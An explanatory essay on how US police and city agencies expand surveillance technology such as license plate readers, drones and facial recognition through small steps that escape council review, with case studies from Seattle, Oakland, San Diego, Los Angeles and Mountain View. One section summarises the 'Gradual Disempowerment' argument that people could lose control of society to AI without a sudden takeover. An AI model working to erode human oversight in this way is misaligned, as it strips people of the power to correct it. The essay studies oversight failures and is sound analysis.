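# Incremental Delegation and the Erosion of Oversight over Public-Sector AI

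## What incremental delegation is and why review can miss it

Incremental delegation is the transfer of authority to a machine, or to the company that supplies it, through a series of small steps rather than by a single decision. Public agencies often adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and older automated software this way. For example, a police department tries a camera system for ninety days and keeps it. It then switches on a new feature when the vendor releases one, gives the next town's department access to its data, and eventually stops asking a second officer to confirm the results. Each step may be sensible. But an elected council that would have held a long hearing on the finished system may never hold one, because nobody proposed it as a whole.

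Governments now have many such systems. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites the 2024 federal inventory, in which major US agencies more than doubled their registered uses of AI within a year. The study compares thirty cases from federal, state and city government and sorts them by purpose. Support-oriented systems widen access to services or reduce paperwork, while control-oriented systems detect violations, monitor behaviour, impose sanctions or restrict access to public services. Cities mostly used AI for support, but they also buy police technology, which fits the description of control-oriented systems, as does software that stops a welfare payment. People subject to control-oriented systems usually did not ask for them and may not know they exist.

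An agency delegates when it lets a machine's output settle, or help to settle, a question its staff used to settle. The agency remains legally responsible. Dedyaev, drawing on earlier work by Peeters and Schuilenburg, describes decision-making authority moving from officials to technical tools, and adds that heavy reliance on private vendors makes those tools harder for outsiders to audit. Oversight is the ability of someone outside the unit that uses a system to find out what it does and to change or stop it. A council that can read reports but cannot cancel anything has only the first part of that ability. A review trigger is an event, such as a purchase above a set price or the use of a new kind of technology, that obliges an agency to seek outside approval. If no trigger applies, oversight depends on someone happening to look at the system.

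### Four degrees of machine authority

Machines in police work hold different amounts of authority, and it helps to separate four degrees: recording, flagging, recommending and acting.

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that reads plates and stores each one with its time and place. Used only this way, it records data without judging any driver, though it determines what evidence will exist later. The same reader flags when it compares each plate with a list of stolen cars and sends an alert on a match. An officer still decides whether to stop the car, but the software has selected it from the thousands that went by. Patrol-planning software recommends when it ranks city blocks by predicted burglaries and proposes where the next patrol should go, so a sergeant who disagrees now needs a reason. A speed-camera system acts if it sends out a fine before anyone has looked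 at the photograph.

A system can climb this ladder without new equipment. A department may change the settings on a reader it bought for recording so that it also sends alerts. Even with no change to the software, if officers begin to treat an alert as sufficient ground for a stop, without checking the plate by eye, the machine has in practice moved from flagging towards acting, whatever the manual requires. A system's authority is also separate from its reach, meaning how many people and places it covers. A system that only records, but does so across a whole city, may matter more than one that issues automatic fines at one junction.

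### Who can review a police department, and when

A city council has its best chance to review police equipment before the purchase, when it votes on the money. Local police in the United States mostly answer to elected local officials, who answer to local opinion. Crump (2016) argues in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* that federal grants can bypass this oversight, because the equipment arrives without elected officials having understood what they were accepting. In 2013, Seattle council member Nick Licata described finding unfamiliar objects on a committee table that turned out to be police drones. "We didn't even know we owned drones," Licata recalled, and a colleague then pointed out that the council had approved them two years earlier. The council had formally reviewed the purchase at the right time, but hadn't noticed what it was approving. A 2014 White House review of police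 equipment found that local elected officials were often absent from decisions about what their police acquired.

Courts become involved later, and only when someone brings a dispute, typically a defendant objecting to evidence or a resident suing. The judge then reviews one search or one arrest, and only if the person affected has learned that the system played a part. An auditor, an official or outside body that checks a system's use against its rules, also arrives after deployment and needs usable records. Those rules are normally the use policy, a written document that sets out what the technology may do, for whom, and how long its data is kept. If the department has widened the policy along the way, an auditor can find full compliance at every stage.

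The public can in principle object at any time, at a hearing or an election, but only to what it knows about. Crump contrasts surveillance, which stays largely out of sight, with military-style equipment, where people eventually see the use of force.

All four kinds of review therefore depend on an event: a budget vote, a lawsuit, a scheduled audit or a news story. An upgrade made between these events can go unreviewed.

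### How a threshold fails

A reasonable rule can miss a large change. In an invented example, a city council requires its police to return for approval before any change that would double the reach of a camera system, measured by the number of vehicles it logs in a day. Over several years the department makes eight upgrades, such as adding a few cameras, fitting better lenses and linking to the cameras of a private car park. Each upgrade multiplies reach by only 1.4, so the council reviews none of them.

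After successive upgrades, reach is 1.4, 1.96, 2.74, 3.84, 5.38, 7.53, 10.54 and 14.76 times what the council first approved. The council meant to review every doubling but has missed a nearly fifteenfold increase. In general, if each step multiplies reach by *r*, *n* steps multiply it by *r* to the power *n*. As long as *r* is above one and below the threshold, this rule never triggers a review, however large the total increase becomes.

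A rule that compared each upgrade with the original approval would trigger a hearing at the third upgrade, when reach is 2.74 times the starting level. If the council approved that level and used it as the new baseline, the rule would trigger another hearing at the sixth. The council would then hold two hearings over eight upgrades, compared with none now.

A department could split a large expansion into small ones to avoid review, but ordinary maintenance and salesmanship produce the same result without anyone intending it. The better rule has a weakness too, because someone must keep the original figure and agree on what to count. Real triggers seldom use reach. They use price or the novelty of a technology, and a free software update to a tool the department already owns may meet neither test. Even a rule that tracked reach perfectly would miss a change in the degree of authority, such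 as when a plate reader starts sending alerts but logs no more cars than before.

The timing of reviews matters as well as their number, because the program becomes harder to end as it grows. After the third upgrade, ending the hypothetical program would mean taking down some cameras and paying off a contract. By the eighth, the department has left analysts' posts unfilled, detectives have learned to begin each case with a plate search, and the subscription is a fixed line in the budget. The possible harm has grown with the program's reach, so late reviewers may also find stronger reasons to end it, but they have to weigh those reasons against expense and disruption that early reviewers would not have faced.

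### A baseline that moves

American privacy law has a version of the same problem. The law-review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) defines a "nick" as a deployment of technology that makes more human information known or used while carrying little or no risk of immediate harm. A "chop" carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Lawmakers and judges mostly ask whether a harm has crossed a threshold, and a nick by definition has not. They also look for harm close to the act that caused it, which leaves out the cumulative effect of many separate acts.

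The article also claims that the threshold shifts, because courts tie it to what people reasonably expect, and people expect what they have got used to. Security cameras once struck people as wildly invasive and now go unremarked, and the article suggests license plate readers are on the same path despite current resistance. A judge who asks what people expect today has no original figure to go back to, unlike the council in the invented city, which could look up what it first approved.

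*Privacy Nicks* reports and rejects a more hopeful view from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who holds that when new tools expand police power, courts strengthen constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kerr is writing about tools that change police power significantly, and that condition is itself a threshold. Courts may well correct a large expansion and still allow eight small ones.

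### Function creep

Function creep, or mission creep, is the use of a system for purposes beyond those for which an agency got approval. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year use the term but that nobody had yet written a paper on the concept. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is what the system is meant to do. A transformative change makes this a different kind of activity, whereas an ordinary upgrade extends the existing one. Because the change is imperceptible, people mistake it for ordinary growth, and it is contestable because they have not had the debate that a change of kind requires.

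This last element separates creep from innovation. In the summary of a talk for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops explains that the concern comes partly from the change and partly from the failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion. The same new use could therefore count as creep in one city and as policy in another that had debated it openly.

Function creep, a change in what a system is used for, overlaps with incremental delegation, but either can happen without the other. If police buy a plate reader to find stolen cars and later use it to trace witnesses, its purpose has changed but it decides no more than before. If officers instead stop verifying its stolen-car alerts, they have given it more authority while still using it for the approved purpose. Checking against a use policy that lists permitted purposes would reveal the witness tracing but not the unverified stops.

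Koops recommends regular reassessment, in which the people responsible examine how a system now functions, argue openly that any change fits the system's purpose, and adjust it where the argument fails. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects that this treats creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems exist to be repurposed and that their makers consider this flexibility a core feature. A new use can do damage even before it happens. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. The software's functions had not changed, so no technical change could have triggered a review.

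The disagreement between Koops and Kornweitz matters less for the design of review than it seems. If repurposing is normal, scheduled reviews are better than reviews triggered by an unusual change, and Koops already recommends regular assessment. Kornweitz questions whether later uses should be judged against the original purpose, since the people under surveillance may have had no part in choosing it.

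### How one step makes the next likelier

The steps in the example so far have been independent of one another, but often they are not. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) studies cases in which decision A, which a person may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later bring about decision B, which that person opposes. A clear logical line between A and B does not prevent this, because the outcome depends on whether the others will draw the line there.

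Volokh uses street cameras to illustrate one mechanism, which works through cost. In decision A, a city installs cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive. In decision B, it adds both. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want only A, and 60 per cent want B, but 30 per cent of each camera-supporting group think the equipment is too expensive. A direct move to B then wins only 42 per cent (70 per cent of 60) and fails. A wins those same voters plus 14 per cent (70 per cent of 20), for a total of 56 per cent, and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to their cost is gone, and B passes with 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted only A gave the first step its majority, and it led to the outcome they liked least.

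Going back is even harder, because some of the people who thought cameras were a waste of money no longer vote to remove them. They now think the city should get full value from what it has bought.

Another mechanism is limited attention. People have little time for policy, so they focus on large changes and either defer to officials on small ones or ignore them. Journalists would rather cover the first step in a sequence than the sixth. Power also matters, because a new program creates employees and beneficiaries with a stake in its growth. Reversal then becomes harder politically as well, since by the eighth upgrade some people's jobs depend on whether the program continues. Attitudes can also shift when people take the existence of a practice as evidence that it is acceptable.

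Volokh does not claim that a first step always leads to the next, and notes that it can sometimes make a later step less likely. He also points out that if voters reject a useful A only because they fear B, everyone loses the benefit of A. A firm barrier against B can therefore help A pass. A city could, for instance, buy cameras that will not work with face recognition. Volokh mostly analyzes legislatures and courts, and largely leaves aside administrative decisions, which matter for police technology. In the camera example, voters at least get a separate vote on B, but if B is a software setting, the department may make the change without a vote.

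### The case for small steps

The classic defence of small steps, Lindblom's (1959) *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, predates these criticisms. Lindblom imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The textbook method would require the administrator to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. This would take an enormous amount of inquiry. The practical alternative is to choose a simple aim, such as keeping prices level, and set most other values aside for the moment. Lindblom calls the textbook method "root" and the practical one "branch". According to *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of University of Utah course notes, administrators using the root method settle goals before they analyse policies, while those using the branch method closely intertwine the two.

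Part of the argument for the branch method is that officials know something about policies close to the present one but can hardly predict the effects of a large change, as Lindblom reasons in a passage that a blog reprinted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012). In the invented city, a council that had to approve the whole fifteenfold system at the outset would be judging something nobody had seen in operation. With a trial of ten cameras, the city could discover that the readers confuse similar plates and end the trial at little expense.

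The rest of Lindblom's argument concerns who corrects mistakes. He concedes that no agency can consider every value, but argues that in a free society almost every interest has a watchdog, some group or agency that protests when others neglect that interest. Small steps make it easier for these watchdogs to foresee the next move and repair damage already done. For example, no part of the US government takes an overall view of income distribution, yet farm groups, unions, school boards and tax authorities shape a policy on it by putting pressure on one another.

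This works only if news of errors reaches people who can act on it. A farmer knows the price of wheat, but a driver whose plate is in a police database generally doesn't know it is there, and so has no reason to join or alert a watchdog. Lindblom admits that some watchdogs are weak, and that one agency may destroy a value before another can protect it.

Lindblom's theory of incrementalism also assumes that steps are reversible. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) tests this and four other assumptions behind the theory against later research. Theories of path dependency, which hold that early choices tend to narrow later ones, have since challenged the assumption of reversibility. Pal still finds that Lindblom's view of limited human reasoning holds up well, so the challenge doesn't undermine Lindblom's case against trying to plan everything at once.

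Finally, someone has to watch the total. Lindblom would disagree, since his watchdogs are supposed to make an overall view unnecessary. But a watchdog that responds only to injuries of a certain size has the same flaw as the council's doubling rule, because it will miss eight injuries just below that size. An agency can learn from small steps if it keeps a running total and can easily reverse them, but it can just as easily keep taking the steps and drop the tally and the means of reversal. *Incrementalism*, a later assessment of Lindblom's influence, finds something similar in policy-making generally, where the approach has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy but its individual rules of thumb are thriving.

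### The wider claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry about small steps to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the future to AI without any sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over that work, they need people less and face less pressure to serve them. Losing influence in one area can then speed its loss in another, as when economic power buys political power, until people can no longer reverse it.

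Evidence from police technology and automated benefits decisions cannot test most of this argument, because every city still depends on its residents' work and taxes, and council records don't cover the feedback between economy, culture and state. The public-sector record can test one link in the argument, namely whether public bodies hand functions to machines step by step while keeping their formal powers of control, and whether they take those functions back once they notice. Frequent cancellations and restored human checks would be evidence against that link, while councils keeping every legal power but seldom managing to use it would be evidence for it.

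## How police acquire technology without a deliberate public decision

A council's best chance to question police equipment is when it votes on the money. That chance shrinks when someone else pays, the price is very low, or the equipment is part of a larger purchase. American police departments have at least seven ways to acquire equipment that reduce the council's chance to question it. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though local rules differ and some councils vote on purchases that others never hear about.

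| Route | Who decides | What the council usually sees | Review trigger avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant | Police apply, a federal agency awards, the council accepts | A sum of money and a broad purpose | Debate over spending local money on a particular tool |
| Free trial | The department and the vendor | Often nothing | The price threshold |
| Gift | The donor and the department; the council may vote to accept | A donation | The budget vote and competitive bidding |
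| Cooperative purchase | Purchasing staff, who adopt another government's contract | A price, if the contract needs a vote | Competitive bidding and negotiation of terms |
| Bundled subscription | The council, in one vote | A package with one total price | A separate decision on each tool |
| Consent agenda | The council, voting on many items at once | A title on a long list | Public discussion |
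| Nondisclosure agreement | The department and a vendor or federal agency | A vague description | Informed approval, even where a vote takes place |

Departments often combine these methods. For instance, a grant may pay for the first year of a subscription, and the council may accept the grant on a consent agenda.

### Three cities and their federal grants

Grants are the best documented route, largely because of Crump's case studies of Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. Crump chose places where journalists or campaigners had already uncovered a problem, so the cases show how the route works but can't be used to estimate how often it causes problems.

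Seattle's police bought a drone for about $82,500 with federal anti-terrorism grant money, without the city council's knowledge. The council had authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million of that money to train first responders, but the authorization didn't mention a drone. Council members learned of the purchase from the press in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of drone flights. The drone flew for about ten minutes at a time and was too loud to follow anyone secretly, and the police chief called it merely an expansion of what patrol officers did every day. But after the news broke, few residents wanted to discuss its merits, and the mayor ended the program in February 2013.

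Seattle's second controversy began with a vote that looked much more like proper review. In May 2012 the council unanimously accepted nearly $5 million in federal port-security money for a wireless network that would carry video from thirty cameras. Police officials told members that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline. They did, but the department also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Reporters later revealed that the network could track anyone carrying a wi-fi device. The city did not turn the network on during the period Crump covers. The two episodes led the council to pass the country's first ordinance requiring council approval before a city department acquires surveillance equipment.

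Oakland's staff were much more open in their 2009 grant proposal for a "domain awareness center", a hub joining the surveillance feeds of the port and the city. The proposal said the center would "ultimately establish a citywide system". In July 2010 the council's public safety committee accepted $2.9 million for it in less than two minutes, without asking a question. The full council then approved it as one of sixty-five items on its consent calendar, a list of supposedly uncontroversial business that members pass with a single vote. The center would collect no new data, so a rule triggered by new cameras would not have covered it. Yet it would let an officer who noticed something odd on a video feed immediately look up which cars had just driven past.

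Three years later the staff asked for up to $2 million more. A council member, Dan Kalb, asked whether all the cameras were on port property, and the city's emergency manager answered that the system would also take in any existing city cameras. The committee unanimously approved the money anyway. But residents had noticed the exchange, which came weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, and by March 2014 a single council meeting drew 149 requests to speak. A closely divided council then confined the center to the port, removed forty traffic cameras from it and barred new capabilities without council approval. A citizen task force wrote the use policy. Oakland did correct its mistake, but it needed determined activists and a national scandal unrelated to the port to do so.

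Police in the San Diego area began using facial recognition without any city council considering it. The Automated Regional Justice Information System, a regional data-sharing body, is part of an association of local governments whose meetings almost no members of the public attend. In 2007 it won a $418,000 research grant from the Justice Department, and officers were using the resulting system by about 2011. An officer photographs someone with a tablet, and the software compares the picture with booking photographs from earlier arrests. Within about fifteen seconds it displays up to ten possible matches in order of confidence, and the officer decides whether one is right. The public learned of the system in 2013, when EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting published their findings. By then 25 agencies were using it.

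The association's board members had been only vaguely aware of it. A review found that unelected officials, mostly from law enforcement, held nine of the fifteen votes on the supervising committee, and recommended giving elected officials a six-to-five majority. Police chiefs objected, and the board settled on six votes for each group. The board did start requiring its approval for grant applications, and in February 2015 it adopted a fairly strict use policy under which officers must delete photographs within 24 hours. By then, about 800 people in 28 agencies had registered to use the tool, and officers already relied on it.

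### Federal money, then and now

Crump's funding totals, though dated, show the scale on which this system grew. The State Homeland Security Program awarded $9.9 billion between fiscal years 2003 and 2014, and the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which paid for Seattle's drone, awarded $8.4 billion. The five largest programs Crump lists, which also include port-security, border and Justice Department grants, total about $25 billion. Most of them published no breakdown by type of equipment, so the amount spent on surveillance is unknown. One that did, the Justice Assistance Grant, helped 113 state and local governments buy license plate readers in its 2012 program year. None of the laws or regulations behind the grants in the three case studies required elected local officials to take part.

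The same homeland-security and justice grants still operate in 2026. According to EFF, which opposes most police surveillance, the federal government reimburses states and cities for equipment, and vendors design and market their products to qualify. Flock Safety, a large license-plate-reader company, offers to help police departments find grants and tailor their applications. The grants often cover only the initial costs. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant paid for the whole first year of a Flock system, so the first decision seemed to cost the city nothing. The city then owed roughly $39,000 a year, or about $156,000 by the end of the fifth year, three times the grant.

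A newer program concentrates its money in a few cities and attaches more conditions. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a Model Cities Initiative of nearly $300 million for two to four cities. In *Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police*, a critique published by the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) lists plate readers, drones, artificial intelligence systems and real-time crime centers among the costs it will cover. Cities must also accept conditions, including cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Grants this large may be harder to approve unnoticed than the purchase of an $82,500 drone, but a council would be deciding on surveillance technology, police funding and immigration policy together.

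Smaller grants still arrive as routine paperwork. In August 2025 a committee report to the Los Angeles City Council (2025) recommended letting the police chief accept a one-year extension of a federal body-camera grant. The same recommendation included the authority to negotiate a new or amended contract, worth up to $250,000, with the police technology company Axon to bring all digital evidence together.

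### Free trials and gifts

EFF reports that in many places, police can try a technology without triggering the rules that would send a purchase to decision-makers outside the department. Free offers can also keep a system in use after police decide to stop paying for it. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided to stop paying $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system that had produced frequent false alarms, but kept using it when the company provided it for free.

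Gifts often come through police foundations, private charities that raise money for a department. The Los Angeles City Clerk's *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council* (2025) records that in September 2025 the council adopted a committee report on a donation of plate-reader equipment from the Los Angeles Police Foundation. The clerk's *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council* (2026) records another the following January, for the Wilshire area. The council voted on each gift, but only on whether to accept free equipment for one part of the city. Members who would rather have spent the donor's money on something else could only refuse it.

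The LAPD's drone expansion combined a pilot program, a donation from the same foundation, and a grant. Percy reports in *After 3,000 flights, LAPD moves to scale DFR program citywide* that the city's police commission voted 5–0 in February 2026 to use the $2.1 million donation after a pilot that the department considered successful. CBS News adds in *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program* that a $1.8 million retail-theft grant would help cover a three-year contract with the manufacturer, Skydio.

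Individuals and companies also donate to police. The billionaire Chris Larsen gave $9.4 million for a San Francisco police center that combines many surveillance feeds. In Atlanta, campaigners had to go to court to establish that public-records law covers some of what the police foundation buys for the department. The ruling helps people find out about purchases after they are made, but it doesn't let the council vote on them first.

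### Purchases that skip the usual steps

Ordinary software can bypass a public decision in much the same way if its price is low. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. For a full purchase, city staff issued a public request for proposals, scored the competing offers and negotiated a contract. Many AI tools never went through this process. Employees could buy a tool with a city purchasing card if it cost less than a set limit, and free or donated tools also fell under the limit. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.

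In cooperative purchasing, which the employees called piggybacking, a city adopts a contract that a vendor has already signed with another government, often without reopening the terms. This saves months of work and may get a small town a better price than it could negotiate alone. But a city that has written new AI safeguards into its standard contract may not get them when it buys this way.

A procurement director interviewed by Johnson and colleagues explained that price limits use cost as a proxy for risk. That may be reasonable for office furniture, but AI can cost very little, and one city in the study had run a generative AI pilot for $5. An IT director elsewhere said there was little way even to see what departments bought below the limit. The gap is avoidable, since another city sent anything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. The study recruited through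 personal contacts and covered mostly large cities, so it can't show how common each arrangement is. Its interviews also cover city software in general rather than police technology specifically, although in one city the police were among the departments that could buy technology without consulting IT.

A full purchase still depends on what the vendor is willing to disclose. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about their AI products. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, and 22 received the lowest score for describing the data behind the system. One vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. Vendors did best at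 explaining what their product was for, and some said they used the form, which the coalition publishes, to attract customers.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for opening a conversation, because an official can follow up on a vague answer. But a council relying on a staff report based on such a form would learn what a tool is meant to do and very little about how often it fails. Many products in the sample were tools such as chatbots and permit-review software, so police vendors may disclose more or less than the vendors in the sample did.

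### Packages and secrecy

Bundling brings the purchase before the council but limits its choices. The LA Local (2026) reported that the city council of Inglewood, California, unanimously approved up to $6.3 million in April 2026 for drones, license plate readers and body-worn cameras from Axon. Any member who wanted body cameras, which record officers' conduct, but not plate readers, which record everyone's cars, could only accept or reject the whole package. Buying this way has good practical reasons, since equipment from one supplier works together and a larger order may bring a discount. A council can keep both the discount and the choice by voting on each tool before it votes on the contract.

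A nondisclosure agreement also leaves the council's vote in place, but it limits what members know when they vote. The best-known example involves cell-site simulators, devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones. For years the FBI made local police sign nondisclosure agreements before they could acquire one, so some councils approved money for equipment they could barely identify.

### Nine votes against a pilot that went ahead

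In Los Angeles in October 2026, by contrast, the city council knew what the police department was proposing. The department wanted to mount 30 Axon license plate readers on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley for three months, at no cost. The Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, had approved the pilot on September 22. *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the council voted 10–4 on October 6 to take over the decision. Two weeks later, its public safety committee voted 3–2 to recommend a veto.

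Before any camera went up, council member Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted an independent audit of how the police and outside agencies had used plate data, board oversight of data sharing, and tighter limits on how many staff could search the system. On October 27, council members voted nine to six in favor of sending the pilot back to the commission, but a veto needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead. The local news site MyNewsLA reported this as an approval in *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), although most members had voted to send the pilot back.

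The pilot survived with only six supporters on the fifteen-member council because the commission's approval stood unless ten members objected. If the pilot had needed a simple majority of the council to begin, it would have failed, with six of the eight votes required. In July the council had voted 8–6 against putting a measure on the ballot that would have let it make police policy, according to Los Angeles City Council District 13's *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes* (2026). The post comes from Soto-Martinez's office, which had backed the measure.

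One argument for a high bar is that it keeps a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from overruling a specialist board each time a police matter becomes controversial. The council's intervention was still useful because it forced the department to answer questions in public. On October 16, between the two council votes, the police chief issued new department-wide guidelines on plate data. John Lee, who supported the pilot, asked the commission to audit it and check the safeguards before any expansion. But that request left the next decision to the commission, which had already approved the pilot.

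### What would make a trial a real test

According to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026), Dean Gialamas, the police department's chief information officer, defended the Los Angeles pilot by telling the committee that it allowed the department to test, evaluate and report back before any longer-term decision. Traci Park, another council member, argued that a department struggling to recruit officers needs the help. Free equipment also spares the city from paying for something that may not work.

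Johnson and colleagues' interviews support this argument more strongly than the vendors' own forms do. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use an AI system, whereas a trial lets them use it first. Several employees regretted the contract terms once problems appeared.

Seattle once used a trial to decide whether to keep cameras in its parks. In 2008 the council agreed to put cameras in three more parks for twenty-one months to find out whether they had a meaningful effect on crime. The city auditor found no evidence that the cameras had reduced crime, and the council ordered them removed, even though the city had spent about $406,000 installing them. The trial had a specific question, a fixed period, an evaluator outside the police department, and a council able to act on the answer.

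Three months is probably too short to answer the same question about car theft. Suppose an area normally has 100 thefts in three months. If thefts occur independently, chance alone typically moves that count by about ten, the square root of 100, so a real fall of 10 per cent would be indistinguishable from chance. Over twenty-one months, the expected count is 700 and a 10 per cent fall is 70 thefts, well above the typical chance variation of about 26. A comparison area without cameras would still be necessary, because theft might have fallen everywhere. A short pilot is better suited to measuring how often the readers misread a plate, since the cameras would produce far more readings than the area has thefts.

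Denver7, a local television station, reported a city official's statement that Flock cameras had helped Denver police recover 446 stolen vehicles and make 528 arrests since the summer of 2024. These numbers are substantial, but they do not measure how many of the cars officers would have found without the cameras. An evaluator could estimate this by comparing recoveries in districts with cameras to those in similar districts without them, provided the city chose the districts and the measure of success before the trial began.

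The evaluation also has to arrive in time. The Los Angeles Police Commission has an inspector general who can do such work. The inspector general's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) examined how well plate readers performed in August and September 2025, but it is dated July 10, 2026, more than nine months after that period. On that schedule, a three-month pilot would end long before anyone outside the police department knew whether it had worked. Police should therefore turn the cameras off when the trial ends and leave them off until the evaluator reports. The vendor should also state in advance what a permanent system will cost.

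The last requirement is that the program must end unless a vote continues it. Without this rule, a trial may only postpone the decision until refusal is harder. *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reports that Los Angeles officials were already pursuing a ten-year technology contract with Axon when the commission approved the company's free cameras.

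## How an approved system gains new uses, users and powers

A council that approves a camera system knows, at best, what the cameras did when it voted. License plate readers can change a great deal later, even if no one buys another camera. Officers can search the stored records for new reasons, and other agencies can gain access to them. The vendor can alter the software, and the department can connect the readers to drones and video.

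### How a passing car becomes a searchable record

Flock Safety's license plate readers check each passing plate against a "hot list" of vehicles police are looking for, and also record details such as the car's make and model. The system keeps records of cars that don't match, which are the majority, and police can search them later. An officer may need only part of a plate, or the color and type of car, to search. Police in Mountain View, California, told their council that older databases could not turn such partial descriptions into leads, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026).

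To find a stolen car on the road, police only need to compare passing license plates with the hot list. A department that wanted nothing else could delete the records of all other plates within seconds. Keeping those records lets police look up where a car was last Tuesday, and an officer decides the purpose of that search only when making it. Police can therefore use the system for a new purpose by running a different query, without new equipment.

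An officer can search only as far back as the department keeps its data. Flock's standard retention period was a month, and the company has announced a cut to one week. ACLU's *Despite new updates, Flock’s creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* quotes Flock's explanation that roughly 90 per cent of searches already happen within a week of collection. With steady traffic, a city that kept records for seven days instead of thirty would hold about 77 per cent less data and lose roughly a tenth of its searches. But agencies can still set a longer period if their rules call for one, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data beyond the week whenever an officer ties a search to a case number.

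### From stolen cars to immigration and protests

Police defend plate readers mainly by citing serious crime. In Berkeley, California, council member Brent Blackaby said the readers had helped police in more than 161 cases and contributed to 83 arrests (The Berkeley Scanner, *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed*, 2026).

Officers elsewhere have searched the same records for other reasons. Berkeley's civilian oversight body, the Police Accountability Board, described some of them in a March 2026 letter included in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The board wrote that the police department's own audit found in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched Berkeley's plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. The board also cited EFF's finding that police had logged searches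 tied to political demonstrations that year. San Diego ended its Flock contract in November 2026 amid suspicion that an officer had used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

A search term is weak evidence of what an officer did next, and a vague term is weaker still. Flock has tried to use its search form to control why officers search. In an email to California police agencies, Flock Safety (2026) said that since July 2025 its software had blocked searches containing keywords related to immigration or reproductive healthcare, and that since December it had also required officers to select a type of offense. Both measures depend on officers making honest entries. An officer helping immigration agents could omit the blocked word and choose an ordinary offense, although an auditor could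 compare the false entry with the case file.

### Mountain View's two lookup settings

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had tried to limit who could search its license plate data. In May 2024 its council approved a pilot with 24 Flock cameras and expected to review it after a year. California law prohibited police from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. The city's policy went further, requiring the police department to approve each California agency's access. About 75 agencies had approval, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

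Two settings in the software undid these limits. One was National Lookup, which Flock Safety says lets users search for one complete plate number across the cameras of every department that has joined the network. It was on for the city's first camera from August 14, 2024, the day that camera began working, until some time in November. Those who searched the camera's data included offices of the federal firearms bureau, two Air Force bases, a federal inspector general and staff at the Lake Mead recreation area, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). Flock had not kept the records needed to tell whether these searches returned anything.

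The other setting, statewide lookup, stayed on much longer, from the start of the program until police turned it off almost seventeen months later, on January 5, 2026. It opened 29 of the city's eventual 30 cameras to California agencies that the department had not approved. The Mountain View Voice found that more than 250 unapproved agencies made roughly 600,000 searches from December 2024 through December 2025. Including the approved agencies, more than four times as many agencies had access as the department had intended.

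That is about 1,500 searches a day. A statewide search covers the cameras of many cities at once, so the officers were not necessarily looking for someone in Mountain View. The total measures how often an outside officer could have found a car there, but the records don't show how often one did. The department also redacted the officers' stated reasons before releasing the records, so the newspaper could not tell how many searches concerned immigration.

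Police audited the system throughout, but mostly examined their own officers' searches. They also checked outside access at random intervals and found no violations. Their later report to the council did not explain why those checks had missed hundreds of thousands of searches. The *Voice* requested the search records in July 2025. The city credits the discovery to an audit the department initiated, while the police chief, Mike Canfield, told the newspaper that its request had partly prompted the deeper review.

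The council's own review had not happened either. The second camera was installed six months after the first, and the department postponed the one-year review until May 2026. Meanwhile, the contract allowed the city manager to approve additional cameras. By January 2026 the city had six more cameras than the council had approved, and the council had not received an evaluation of any of them.

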